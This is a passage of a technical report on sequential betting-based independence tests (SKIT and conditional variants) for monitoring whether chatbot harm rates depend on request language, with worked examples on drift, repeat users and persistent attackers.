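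The gambler can bet using the classifier's confidence or round it to a guess of −1 or +1. In the running example, the best possible classifier guesses correctly 50.2% of the time, because nearly all outputs are harmless and most exchanges change nothing. The rounded version still pays +1 or −1 in the same rounds as the ideal kernel witness, since the uninformative guesses cancel. The confidence version pays 0.31 for a win, so with half the wealth staked it needs about 6,100 rounds, compared with 2,240 for the rounded version.

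The choice of model matters too. A plain logistic regression, which adds separate contributions from the input and the harm score, cannot distinguish real combinations from exchanged ones, because both contain the same inputs and harm scores. It needs terms that multiply the input by the harm score. Alternatively, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a test that predicts Y from X and bets that the errors will be smaller for real combinations than for exchanged ones. An operator who already has a model that predicts harm from the prompt could use it for this test.

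Podkopaev and Ramdas compared SKIT with a small neural network and, in some cases, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a combination by the labels of the most similar earlier ones. They allowed 5,000 records in the simulations.

| Data | Better test |
|---|---|
| Spherical model | SKIT |
| Rapidly oscillating dependence | Classifier |
| Up to 50 coordinates, of which five carry the dependence | Classifier |
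| Points on several nested circles | Classifier |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | Classifier, with half as much data |

SKIT did better when the dependence was smooth and spread over the whole range of the data, and the classifiers did better when it was confined to particular coordinates or small regions. Prompt embeddings seem closer to the second case, which favours a classifier. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to kernels, because SKIT again used a broad bandwidth for the oscillating data. The classifier also had plenty of informative examples in all these simulations. When harmful outputs are rare, a neural network may need many of them before it learns anything, while a kernel witness can point in the right direction after the first.

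### Learning the payoff and the stake together

Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2024), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, drop the separate rule for the stake. They train a neural network to maximise the log wealth that it would have earned on all earlier records. To test independence, the network g scores two records together, once as they are and once with their Y values exchanged, and the round multiplies wealth by

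1 + g(real) − g(exchanged).

The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the multiplier is always positive. A network that finds no pattern can bet nothing by giving both versions the same score. After each batch of records, the network trains on all the records so far and then bets on the next batch.

This directly pursues the gambler's goal, whereas a classifier is trained to recognise exchanged records and a separate rule sets the bets. The experiments do not show that it finds dependence faster. Pandeva and colleagues used the independence version to test whether two sets of points have the same distribution, by testing whether a point is independent of the label for its set. It had less power than the best sequential tests, including a version of their own method that compared the two sets directly.

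### The leave-one-out rule

The other methods still need a rule for the stake. In the running example, staking the ideal 91% of wealth instead of half would shorten the ideal gambler's wait from 2,240 rounds to about 1,570, a useful reduction but much smaller than the effect of a tenfold change in harm rates.

A rule called GRAPA chooses the stake λ that would have earned the most so far, meaning the one that maximises the average of ln(1 + λf) over past payoffs f. Podkopaev and colleagues use a quick approximation that divides the sum of past payoffs by the sum of their squares and caps the result at 0.9. In their simulations with symmetry-based payoffs, this approximation tended to give slightly more power than the online Newton step.

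Both rules set the stake using the payoffs of earlier, worse witnesses. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how well the current witness would have done in past rounds. For each past round, they learn a witness from all the other past rounds, including later ones, and compute its payoff on the round left out. The stake is the λ that maximises the average of ln(1 + λf) over these payoffs.

Suppose the first harmful output in the running example is in another language, the next three are in the minority language, and all four are paired with harmless outputs in other languages. The first harmful output gives the witness the wrong sign, so the actual payoffs in the four rounds are 0, −1, +1 and +1, and GRAPA stakes one third. The leave-one-out payoffs are 0, +1, +1 and +1, because a witness that has seen the other three harmful outputs has the right sign. The leave-one-out rule therefore does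 not count a loss that the current witness would not repeat.

It also bets almost all its wealth after only three imagined wins. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues cap the bet, with a limit that starts low and rises as evidence about the witness accumulates. With their settings, the cap is meant to keep the expected loss in any round below 10% of wealth, with a probability of about 80%. This is approximate because their calculation leaves out one source of error. The cap gives up some early power so that wealth grows faster later, which can be a disadvantage when dependence is strong enough to detect within a few rounds.

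They ran each test 1,000 times. On some tasks that compare two distributions, the capped rule raised power by over 5% compared with the online Newton step and GRAPA. On the others, it did about as well or slightly better. To test independence, they used three problems: the oscillating density, an X-shaped cloud of points, and two types of simulated brain cell in a rat exploring a box. The leave-one-out rule beat both competitors even without the cap. They chose the bandwidths to suit the online Newton step, so the comparison did not favour their own rule.

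The advantage depends on the data not changing. The rule treats every past round as an equally good guide to the next one, which is reasonable if the records are exchangeable. Suppose harmful outputs clustered around one drug for a month, and a model update then fixed that problem but created a similar one for another drug. The leave-one-out payoffs would still be high, because most of them come from the first month, and the gambler would keep betting heavily on a pattern that no longer exists. The online Newton step would also take time to adjust, but its guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs. Xu and colleagues tested their rule only on unchanging data.

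A stake that suits last month's traffic does not by itself cause false alarms, because the imagined payoffs help set the stake but are never counted in the gambler's wealth.

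## What drift and linked records do to the guarantee

Drift can also break the 5% limit. If inputs and harm scores both change over time, they look related even when they have nothing to do with each other. In 1926, George Udny Yule described these "nonsense correlations" between time series. SKIT is much less prone to this mistake than a batch test, but only under conditions that chat logs do not always meet.

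### Dependence created by pooling

Suppose a chatbot launches in a new country on the same day its operator releases a new model. The minority language's share of requests jumps from 10% to 50%, and the harm rate jumps from 0.1% to 2% in every language. Language and harm are independent both before and after that day. The table shows the average results for 5,000 requests from each period.

| Period | Minority-language requests | Harmful outputs among them | Other requests | Harmful outputs among them |
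|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 0.5 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| After | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Whole log | 3,000 | 50.5 | 7,000 | 54.5 |

Over the whole log, the harm rate is 1.7% in the minority language and 0.8% elsewhere. Pooling two periods of equal length gives a covariance equal to a quarter of the product of the two jumps, here 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.019 = 0.0019. This is slightly larger than the covariance of 0.0017 from the genuine dependence in the running example.

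A permutation test would therefore reject independence. Shuffling puts about 31.5 of the 105 harmful outputs in the minority language on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The actual count is four standard deviations higher, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would match it. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that tests which take their threshold from a standard distribution have the same weakness.

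### Exchanging neighbours

Shuffling can pair a request from before the launch with a harm score from after it. SKIT swaps harm scores only between the two records in a round. These records are normally next to each other in the log, so they usually come from the same side of any change.

The payoff formula shows what happens when they do not. Let μ_X1 and μ_X2 be the mean embeddings of the first and second input in a round, and μ_Y1 and μ_Y2 those of the two harm scores. If all four values are independent, the mean payoff is

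½ ⟨ĝ, (μ_X2 − μ_X1) ⊗ (μ_Y2 − μ_Y1)⟩,

as Podkopaev and colleagues show in one of their proofs. This is zero if either difference is zero. The bet is therefore fair whenever the inputs or the harm scores keep the same distribution within the round, even if the other side changes.

In the example, at most one round contains a record from each period. With the ideal witness, that round's mean payoff is the product of the two jumps, 0.4 × 0.019 = 0.0076, and the mean payoff of every other round is zero. If the launch falls between two rounds, the bet is fair throughout.

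Podkopaev and colleagues require that, from each record to the next, the distribution of either X or Y stays the same. Both can still change over the life of the log, for example if the language mix shifts on Monday and the harm rate on Friday. Pooling the week's records would again create a covariance, but no round would include both changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas, whose classifier-based test needs the same condition, add in a footnote that the distributions may change in any way between rounds.

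The main experiment on drift relies on that freedom. Podkopaev and colleagues let the mean of X follow 2c sin(t) and the mean of Y follow 3c sin(t), where t is the round number and c sets the size of the swings. The noise in X and Y was either independent or correlated. The two cases are hard to tell apart in plots because the shared wave makes X and Y look dependent in both. When the noise was independent, SKIT kept its false alarm rate below the limit, but batch HSIC did not. When the noise was correlated, SKIT had high power.

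Both records in a round had the same t, so the wave moved only between rounds. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem but does not test the difficult case, drift within a round. If the wave had advanced with every record, the means of X and Y would have risen or fallen together within each round. The product of the two shifts would never have been negative, so a gambler betting on a positive association would have had an unfair advantage.

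### How much both sides can move

Two counterexamples show that the condition is necessary. In the first, from Podkopaev and colleagues, X and Y are independent coin tosses with a small upward trend that fades over time: X_t = (V_t + 1 − 1/t)/2, where V_t is 0 or 1, and Y_t follows the same formula with its own coin. With linear kernels, the mean payoff in round t has size ⅛ × [1/(2t(2t − 1))]². This is never zero, so wealth is not a martingale, but it shrinks so fast that the mean payoffs from the second round on add up to about 0.001.

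In their second counterexample, Podkopaev and Ramdas let X_t = t + W_t and Y_t = t + V_t, where W_t and V_t are independent coin tosses. Both values rise by one per record on average. They construct a sequence of classifiers that tracks this rise and has a mean payoff of 11/64, or about 0.17, in every round. A test using those classifiers is certain to reject independence eventually, even though X_t and Y_t are independent at every t.

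Neither paper covers how the false alarm rate depends on the amount of drift. The following bound is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose the gambler never stakes more than half of its current wealth and, under the null hypothesis, the mean payoff in round t, given all earlier rounds, is at most a fixed number b_t ≥ 0.

1. Expected wealth after round t is at most K_(t−1) × (1 + ½b_t), which is at most K_(t−1) × exp(½b_t).
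2. Divide the wealth after each round by exp(½(b₁ + … + b_t)). This adjusted wealth starts at 1 and has no expected growth, so it is a test supermartingale.
3. Let B be the sum of all the b_t. If wealth ever reaches 1/α, adjusted wealth reaches at least 1/(α × exp(½B)). By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most α × exp(½B).

The false alarm rate is therefore at most α × exp(½B). For independent records, b_t can be half the product of two distances, the distance between μ_X1 and μ_X2 and the distance between μ_Y1 and μ_Y2. This choice of b_t is valid for any witness of length 1, including a badly learned one.

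The table applies the bound at α = 5% to different ways of moving between the two periods in the example.

| Change in traffic | Sum of the b_t | Bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One abrupt jump | 0.0076 | 5.02% |
| 180 abrupt jumps, all within rounds | 1.37 | 9.9% |
| Steady change over 10,000 requests | 0.0000004 | 5.000001% |
| Traffic alternates between the two states for 1,000 requests | 3.8 | 33% |
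| Traffic alternates between the two states for 1,600 requests | 6.1 | over 100% |

Steady change adds almost nothing because each round contains only a tiny part of both shifts, and the bound multiplies those two parts. A permutation test pools the rounds, so the full shifts affect it. Over the same 10,000 requests, steady change creates a pooled covariance of 0.4 × 0.019 / 12 = 0.0006.

A single update, however drastic, can raise the false alarm rate from 5% to at most 7.5%. The payoff is at most 1 and the stake at most half the current wealth, so one unfair round can multiply wealth by at most 1.5. An operator who knows when the update happened can avoid the higher false alarm rate by dropping one record, so that the next round starts after the update.

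Changes that later reverse still add up, because when the minority share and the harm rate both fall back, both differences are negative and their product is again positive. An operator who expects many such changes can raise the alarm threshold in advance. To allow for 50 jumps of the size in the example, the operator would multiply the threshold by exp(½ × 50 × 0.0076) = 1.21, raising it from 20 to about 24. But the operator has to guess the size of future changes in the harm rate, which is the quantity under observation.

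### Two populations in one log

Alternation can arise when a log merges the feeds from two regions line by line. Suppose the first region receives 10% of its requests in the minority language and its model has a harm rate of 0.1%, while the figures for the second region are 50% and 2%. Language and harm are independent within each region, but every round contains one record from each region.

With the ideal witness, the gambler wins in 0.90% of rounds and loses in 0.14%. This false signal never stops, and at half stake it grows wealth to 20 in about 1,100 rounds. The genuine dependence in the running example is weaker and takes about 2,240 rounds.

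If requests from the two regions arrive in random order, about half the rounds contain one of each, and the mean payoff falls to 0.0038, still above the running example's 0.0034. The alarm is no longer strictly false, because minority-language requests are more likely to come from the region with the worse model, so language does predict harm in the combined traffic. But the operator would still be wrong to conclude that the model treats the language worse, which is a reason to use tests that condition on the kind of request.

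Staged rollouts, in which a company gives a new version to some users before others, can have the same effect, depending on how the company chooses those users. If it picks them at random, both versions receive the same mix of languages. The harm rate may still differ from one record to the next, but the distribution of inputs does not, so the bet stays fair. If the company releases the version country by country, the harm rate and the distribution of inputs both differ between versions, and the log contains a mix of records from both until the rollout ends.

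*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes shadow deployment, in which a candidate version runs on the same inputs as the current one but users never see its outputs. The operator can then keep a separate log for each version, which avoids mixing their records. However, users cannot react to answers they never see, so a shadow log provides little evidence about harm that develops over several turns.

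Averaging SKIT's final wealth over many random orderings of the log is valid for i.i.d. records, but shuffling recreates the problem when the records drift. In a shuffled log, half the rounds would combine a record from before the launch with one from after it, and the mean payoff would again be 0.0038 per round. An operator who suspects drift should keep the records in chronological order.

### Users who come back

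The calculations so far assume that records do not influence one another, but in chat logs they often do. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes a public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, that has a million conversations from at most 210,000 IP addresses, or nearly five per address on average.

Podkopaev and colleagues prove that SKIT tolerates some links. The null hypothesis becomes that X and Y are independent within each new record, given everything in earlier rounds. Their Assumption 2 then adds two requirements for the two records in a round:

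- There are no cross-links. Once the first harm score is known, the first input says nothing more about the second harm score. Once the first input is known, the first harm score says nothing more about the second input.
- Given the earlier rounds, either the two inputs or the two harm scores are exchangeable.

Inputs may therefore be linked to other inputs, and outputs to other outputs. A user may send two similar requests in a row, and a failing safety filter may let through several harmful outputs in a row. Two requests in the same language give a payoff of exactly zero, so long sessions in one language slow the test but do not bias the bet.

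The paper's only naturally linked data are daily temperatures in four European and four South African cities. SKIT found dependence between nearby cities. The paper assumes that the conditions hold for these data, but they may not. Weather systems travel, so today's temperature in one city can help predict tomorrow's in another, which is a cross-link.

In a chat log, a cross-link appears when a model refuses a request and the user tries again with different wording. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, found such retries in real logs. One user submitted the same question twice in a month. The model refused once and answered once, and the user continued only the conversation in which it answered. Another user resubmitted, word for word, a well-known jailbreak prompt, a text meant to get around a model's safety training.

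For yes/no values of X and Y, a short calculation gives the size of the bias. If the two records in a round have the same distribution of inputs or of harm scores, and the witness bets on harm in the minority language, the mean payoff is

−Cov(X₁, Y₂) − Cov(X₂, Y₁).

The opposite witness has the same mean payoff with the opposite sign. In an extreme case, every user whose request the model refuses immediately tries again in the minority language, and the retry falls in the same round. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that about 2.5% of responses in the LMSYS data were refusals, and fewer than 1% in WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models. At a refusal rate of 2.5%, with harmful outputs as rare as in the running example, the mean payoff is 0.000065. The bound on the false alarm rate would take over 20,000 rounds to double.

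The bias is small because nearly every output is harmless, so knowing that an output was harmless barely helps predict whether a retry will follow. The bias would be much larger if Y recorded refusals. If an operator tested whether the model refuses some languages too often, the mean payoff would have a magnitude of 0.022, and the bound would double after about 60 rounds. On a busy service, other people's requests usually arrive between the refusal and the retry, so the two rarely share a round.

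### One persistent attacker

A single attacker can cause more trouble than all the retries, even if no records within a round are linked. Suppose attackers are equally common in every language, and one finds a prompt that works and uses it repeatedly. Like anyone else, this attacker has a 10% chance of writing in the minority language. Each harmful output shares a round with an ordinary request from another user.

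If the attacker writes in the minority language, SKIT raises the alarm after about eleven harmful outputs. It needs at least ten, and about one round in ten adds no evidence because the other request is also in the minority language. The chance of a misleading alarm from this attacker alone is therefore 10%, twice the intended limit. Lowering α to 1% hardly helps, because the alarm then comes after about fifteen harmful outputs instead of eleven.

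An attacker who writes in another language can also trigger the alarm, after about ninety harmful outputs. In that case the witness bets that harm is less common in the minority language, and the bet wins only when the ordinary request is in that language.

The null hypothesis is false here given the earlier rounds. After a few attacks, the earlier records can be used to predict which language the next harmful output will probably be in. The test correctly detects an association between language and harm in this log, but the association comes from a single attacker, so it isn't evidence of how the model treats other speakers of the language. The 5% limit doesn't address this problem, because it protects against chance variation between records.

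Prompts also spread between users. *RAW* describes a family of jailbreak templates that circulated in slightly different versions. If a template causes harmful outputs no matter who sends it, an alarm about that kind of prompt is correct and useful, but an alarm about the language it happened to spread in is not.

### Choosing which records to compare

The most direct remedy is to keep one record per user, so that the persistent attacker counts only once. One record per conversation is not enough, because a user can retry in a new conversation, as the examples in *RAW* show. The operator also has to choose the record without looking at both its input and its harm score, for instance by always taking the first.

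If each user has five conversations, keeping only one per user means collecting 30,000 conversations to get the 6,000 records SKIT needs in the running example. It may also discard most of the harmful outputs if attackers succeed only after several attempts. Alternatively, we could treat everything a user does in a week as one record, with the first request as X and "at least one harmful output" as Y. Heavy users then have more chances to produce a harmful output, so the test may detect that speakers of one language use the system more.

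Identifying users is difficult too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users over time, treats each scrambled IP address in WildChat as a user. It calls this far less reliable than the logins and cookies available for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and interprets the WildChat results with caution. People in an office may share one address, and an attacker can easily change addresses. The paper also excludes WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the log's non-conversational activity, and checks its results with "templated" conversations removed. A script that sends thousands of near-identical prompts counts as a persistent user here, whether or not it is malicious.

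Pairing records from the same hour limits the effect of drift. Suppose the minority share swings between 10% and 50% every day as different countries wake up, and the harm rate swings with it between 0.1% and 2%. If both follow a sine wave, two records an hour apart have a mean payoff of at most 0.00013. Doubling the bound would take more than 10,000 rounds at this payoff, or over a year at one round per hour. If reviewers instead pair a daytime record with a nighttime one, the mean payoff can reach 0.0076.

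On a busy service, consecutive records arrive within seconds of each other, so the rule matters mainly for small systems and hand-labeled samples. Records close in time are also more likely to come from the same session. To avoid this, the operator can require records from two different users within the same hour. SKIT can also bet on larger groups of records, but drift is then a greater concern because both distributions have to stay steady for longer.

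An operator can handle rollouts by pairing records only within the same model version. The operator holds each record until another from that version arrives, and can still use one witness and one wealth for all versions. If two versions serve different countries but each has a stable mix of users, this makes every bet fair again. Pairing within versions matters for any log kept over a long period. For example, the largest public release of WildChat covers April 2023 to July 2025 and mixes six OpenAI models, the oldest of them GPT-3.5, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Pairing within versions cannot help with changes that the log does not label, such as an edit to the documents a system retrieves.

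These rules can be combined, so that each round pairs records from two different users, with the same version and hour. The choice of partner should depend only on those labels, not on the harm scores. None of the rules makes a log i.i.d., and no published experiment has tested SKIT on a real chat log, with or without these rules.

### Tests built for linked data

Statisticians have developed batch tests for linked records. Podkopaev and colleagues describe one by Kacper Chwialkowski and Arthur Gretton, which preserves the links within each sequence by shifting the whole sequence of Y values along the sequence of X values instead of shuffling them one by one. The test requires that the distributions do not drift and that links fade with time, and its false alarm rate approaches α only as the log grows. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* also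 extends kernel methods to dependent samples.

*Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) presents a test that allows the distributions to drift. The test sets its threshold with a dependent wild bootstrap, a simulation method for records linked over time. Like the other batch tests, it is not designed for repeated looks at the data. SKIT does not assume that links between records fade or that distributions stay steady over the long run, but it has stricter requirements within each round.

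Another approach is to include recent history in the comparison. Zheng and Zhang do this in a betting test that compares two responses to the same input, for example from two versions of a model. Their null hypothesis is that both responses have the same distribution, given the input and everything that came before. The false alarm guarantee doesn't require the records to be independent.

Their test learns its bets from earlier cases with similar inputs. When records are linked, they also require the last few inputs and responses to be similar. This fits the case of an attacker whose next prompt depends on the last few answers. A longer history makes good matches harder to find, and they prove no power guarantee for the extended version. Unlike SKIT, which tests whether harm depends on the input, their test compares two responses.

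### Dependence that changes over time

When the distributions drift, the alternative hypothesis is that X and Y were dependent at some point in the log. An alarm may therefore be caused by a problem the operator has already fixed. The proof that SKIT eventually detects dependence covers only i.i.d. records. Podkopaev and colleagues note that weaker conditions would be enough but do not specify them.

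One test of SKIT used dependence that appeared gradually. In the model Y = βX + noise, β rose from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.02 and then stayed there. Each step lasted 100, 200 or 400 records, so the dependence reached full strength after 500, 1,000 or 2,000 records. SKIT detected it consistently in all three settings.

This drift was favourable because the dependence grew without changing direction, so what the gambler learned early on stayed useful. An update can also reverse the direction. Suppose that after 4,000 requests in the running example, the operator releases a model that lowers the harm rate in the minority language to 0.1% but raises it to 2% in all others. At that point a typical gambler has a wealth of about 7.6 and a witness that bets on harm in the minority language.

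That witness is now wrong and stays wrong for about another 4,000 requests, until the new records outweigh the old ones. The first loss halves the gambler's wealth to 3.8. The online Newton step then cuts the stake to zero, so the gambler neither loses nor wins anything for the rest of the period. Once the witness is correct again, the gambler still needs about seven wins, because the recent losses make the rule raise the stake slowly.

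By this rough calculation, which ignores lucky and unlucky rounds, the alarm comes about 7,900 requests after the update. A gambler who started over at the update would need about 5,000. Outdated records delay the old gambler by more than its accumulated wealth speeds it up, which is one argument for restarting after an update.

Other rules for the stake may adapt even more slowly. Xu and colleagues point out that the universal portfolio, one of the methods they compared, gives the same result whatever the order of past payoffs, so a loss from last year counts as much as one from yesterday.

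The operator can also have the gambler learn the witness from only the latest 2,000 records. The witness would then reverse after about 1,000 new ones. This keeps the false alarm guarantee wherever the bets are otherwise fair, because the payoff rule still depends only on the past. But in the running example, 2,000 records contain only about six harmful outputs, so the witness would be less reliable when nothing changes. An operator who doesn't know how often the traffic will change can split the starting wealth between one gambler who learns from all the records and another who learns only from recent ones.

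## What a detected dependence means, and tests that condition on the request

An operator may learn nothing new from a SKIT alarm, because harm depends on the input in almost every deployed system. Requests for help with a weapon, for example, lead to harmful outputs more often than requests for a recipe. An operator who gives SKIT whole prompt embeddings should therefore expect it to reject independence eventually, even if the system treats all its users alike. Conversely, a system that is equally harmful whatever the input has no dependence to detect.

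Testing language instead of the whole prompt may not avoid the problem. The language of a request should not affect how safe the answer is, but speakers of different languages may also ask for different things. The table shows four invented systems in which only risky requests, such as those about weapons, can lead to harmful outputs. Each cell gives the figure for the minority language first, then the figure for all other languages.

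| System | Risky share of requests | Harm rate for risky requests | Harm rate for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | 5% / 5% | 40% / 2% | 2% / 0.1% |
| Different requests | 40% / 2% | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| Hidden disparity | 1% / 10% | 10% / 1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Harmful to everyone | 10% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 2% / 2% |

The system with unequal treatment and the system with different requests both have the harm rates of the running example, and SKIT raises the alarm after about 6,000 interactions in either case. Only the system with unequal treatment answers the same kind of request less safely in the minority language. In the system with the hidden disparity, a risky request is ten times as likely to get a harmful answer in the minority language, but SKIT has nothing to detect. SKIT also has nothing to detect in the system that is harmful to everyone, which produces 200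 harmful outputs per 10,000 requests, seven times as many as the running example.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same problem in audits of hiring and credit rankings. A ranking may be correlated with gender only because gender is correlated with education. It may also look fair on average while placing women below men with identical qualifications.

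### Comparing requests of the same type

Let A be the language of a request, C its type and Y the harm score. A and C are both parts of the input X. A and Y are conditionally independent given C if, within each type of request, the harm score has the same distribution in every language. This holds for the system with different requests but not for the system with the hidden disparity.

If there are only a few types, SKIT needs just one change to test this. The operator pairs each record with the next one of the same type, just as the earlier rule pairs records within a model version, so that SKIT exchanges Y values only between records of the same type. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) likewise notes that when C takes only a few values, the problem reduces to ordinary independence tests within each value.

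For the system with unequal treatment, a gambler with the ideal witness needs about 110 rounds of risky requests. Risky requests are 5% of traffic, so collecting enough of them takes about 4,400 requests in total. This is about the same as the 4,500 SKIT needs without pairing by type, because the wait depends mainly on the number of harmful outputs, and pairing by type still uses all of them. The hidden disparity takes about 90,000 requests to detect, because only one request in 1,000 is both risky and in the minority language.

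The result depends on how the operator defines the types. If "risky" covers both lock-picking and explosives, and minority-language speakers ask more often about explosives, the test may reject for the same harmless reason as before. Finer types reduce this problem but leave fewer records to pair.

The labels also have to mean the same thing in every language. Suppose a classifier labels half of the risky minority-language requests as ordinary in the system with different requests. In 10,000 requests, the "ordinary" category contains 800 minority-language requests with ten harmful outputs, and 8,820 others with none. The test will eventually reject, even though the model treats both groups the same way.

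An operator could avoid defining types by using the prompt's embedding as C. But if the embedding reveals the language, C determines A, so conditional independence holds automatically, however badly the model treats the minority language. Even if the embedding doesn't reveal the language, no two prompts have the same C, so there are no exact matches to pair.

### What the impossibility results rule out

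Shah and Peters proved that this difficulty is unavoidable when C is continuous. If a test keeps its false alarm rate below α for every distribution in which A and Y are conditionally independent given C, its power is at most α against every alternative, at any sample size. At α = 5%, the operator could do as well by ignoring the log and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

C can explain a dependence through details too fine for the test to detect. If harm depends on language in a log, we can change the digits of C after the tenth decimal place so that they encode the language. Language and harm are then conditionally independent given the new C, but the log looks almost the same. A test could check for this particular code, but there are endlessly many others. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) summarises the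 result: for any test, sample size and dependent distribution, there is a conditionally independent distribution that the test cannot distinguish from the dependent one.

Shuffling the Y values avoids this problem in tests of ordinary independence. A test of conditional independence would have to shuffle Y only among records with identical C, but when C is continuous, each such group contains one record.

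Collecting more data does not help, even though many sequential tests eventually reject any false null hypothesis. Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas (2023), in *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference*, let the test collect any number of records before its first look and then continue forever. They show that if the test's worst-case false alarm rate is at most α, its long-run chance of ever rejecting is still at most α against any alternative.

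These results rule out a test that works without assumptions about how C is related to A and Y. They do not apply to tests with a few request types, tests that assume the relations with C are simple enough to learn, or tests that assume the operator knows the distribution of A given C. He and Sutherland also mention the open question of whether a test's false alarm rate could settle at α for each distribution, but arbitrarily late for some.

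### Subtracting what the request predicts

Shah and Peters' solution assumes that models can learn how A and Y each depend on C. The operator trains one model to predict A from C and another to predict Y from C, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each record. If A and Y are independent given C and the predictions are accurate, these products average zero.

In the system with different requests, 69% of risky requests are in the minority language and 5% of risky requests get harmful outputs. Each harmful answer to a risky minority-language request contributes (1 − 0.69) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.295, and each harmful answer to a risky request in another language contributes (0 − 0.69) × (1 − 0.05) = −0.655. In 10,000 requests, there are 20 harmful answers in the first group and nine in the second, so their contributions add up to zero. The contributions from harmless outputs also cancel.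 Without subtracting the rates for risky requests, language and harm have a clear positive covariance.

The batch test built on these products is called the generalised covariance measure. Small errors in one prediction model matter less if the other is accurate, because the bias is the product of both errors. This product has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if each error falls by slightly more than half whenever the data increase 16-fold.

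Waudby-Smith and colleagues give an anytime-valid version that requires a slightly faster rate. They describe it as the first anytime-valid test of conditional independence that does not require the distribution of A given C. Its guarantee is approximate, with the false alarm rate approaching α as the operator collects more records before the first look.

The generalised covariance measure can miss dependence that changes direction. If requests in the minority language get worse answers about weapons but better ones about drugs, the positive and negative products of residuals may cancel.

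Running SKIT on the prediction errors would not avoid this, as an example from Shah and Peters shows. Let A be C times one random number and Y be C times another, independent one. A and Y are conditionally independent given C, but both vary more when C is large. Their prediction errors therefore tend to be large together, and SKIT would eventually reject independence.

### Randomising the input

The operator can avoid these problems by choosing A at random. Suppose the operator writes a set of test prompts in both languages and flips a coin to decide which version of each prompt to send. The operator then knows the distribution of A given C exactly, because the coin flip determines it. The model-X assumption is that this distribution is known. Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, point out that it holds by design in randomised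 clinical trials and in surveys that assign attributes at random.

Their test multiplies wealth after each record by

h(A, Y, C) / average of h(a, Y, C) over random draws a.

Here h is any nonnegative function chosen beforehand, and the draws come from the known distribution of A given C. Under conditional independence, the actual A is another draw from that distribution, so the multiplier averages 1. A good choice for h is the estimated probability of the observed harm score given A and C. As in SKIT, a bad estimate only slows the test.

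Suppose the operator sends risky prompts to the system with unequal treatment and correctly guesses harm rates of 40% and 2%. The average probability of a harmful output is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%, which gives these multipliers:

| Output | Minority language | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.40/0.21 = 1.90 | 0.02/0.21 = 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.60/0.79 = 0.76 | 0.98/0.79 = 1.24 |

Each row averages 1, so the bet is fair whatever the actual harm rate. With these harm rates, wealth reaches 20 after about 25 prompts on average, while detecting the same difference in live traffic takes over 4,000 requests. The randomised test is faster because every prompt is risky and half are in the minority language.

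When A has many possible values, such as names from a long list, the operator can estimate the average from a few random draws. Grünwald and colleagues warn that this average must include the actual value. Suppose a harmful output has h = 0.40 or 0.02 with equal probability, and the operator divides the actual value by the value for a single random draw. The ratio is 1 half the time, 20 a quarter of the time and 0.05 a quarter of the time, so it averages about 5.5 under the null hypothesis. Dividing instead by the mean of the actual and drawn values brings the average back to 1.

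The test also remains valid under drift, because the fairness of the bets depends only on the coin. The prompts may change, the developer may update the model halfway through, and the operator may adjust the coin in response to earlier results. However, the conclusion applies only to the test prompts. A translated prompt can differ from the original in clarity or tone as well as language, so randomly varying a name or a few dialect words isolates the cause better than translating the whole prompt.

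*Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) uses prediction errors instead of probabilities. A model learns to predict Y from A and C. For each new record, the test replaces A with a random draw and bets that the prediction will get worse. Under conditional independence, the real and drawn values are equally likely to give the better prediction.

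Wealth grows fastest with the method of Grünwald and colleagues if the gambler knows the true probabilities. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues found in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) that betting on prediction errors can be faster in practice, because probabilities are hard to estimate. They tested whether three HIV mutations affect drug resistance. For the mutation with a small effect, most tests based on prediction errors rejected independence, but a version of the probability-based test did not. No test rejected independence for a mutation considered unimportant. Pandeva and colleagues also adapted their neural network to this setting. In a simulation with a known distribution of A given C, it needed fewer observations than the test of Shaer and colleagues.

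### When the distribution has to be estimated

In live traffic, users choose their own language, so the operator has to estimate how common each language is for each kind of request. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) observes that researchers usually fit this distribution on the same data they test and then treat it as known. Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, give a batch test that needs only the mean and variance of A given C. This doesn't make estimation easier when A is a yes/no feature, such as whether a request is in the minority language, because the mean then determines the whole distribution.

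Estimation errors are especially dangerous in sequential tests. If the drawn languages differ slightly from the real ones, a gambler with enough data can learn the difference and profit from it, even when conditional independence holds.

Reyero-Lobo and colleagues show that the damage may be limited when the gambler bets on prediction errors. Under conditional independence, language does not help to predict harm once the request is known, so a good model learns to ignore it. Replacing the language with a badly chosen draw then hardly changes the prediction. Their bound on the false alarm rate over N rounds with a fixed stake λ is

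α × exp(λ × (a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N)),

plus the probability that the assumed error limits fail. Here a_n is the error in the estimated distribution in round n and b_n measures how far the prediction model still is from the best one, which ignores A. If either error is small, that round adds little to the bound. But an operator can't calculate the bound from a log, because both errors depend on the unknown truth.

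### He and Sutherland's kernel test

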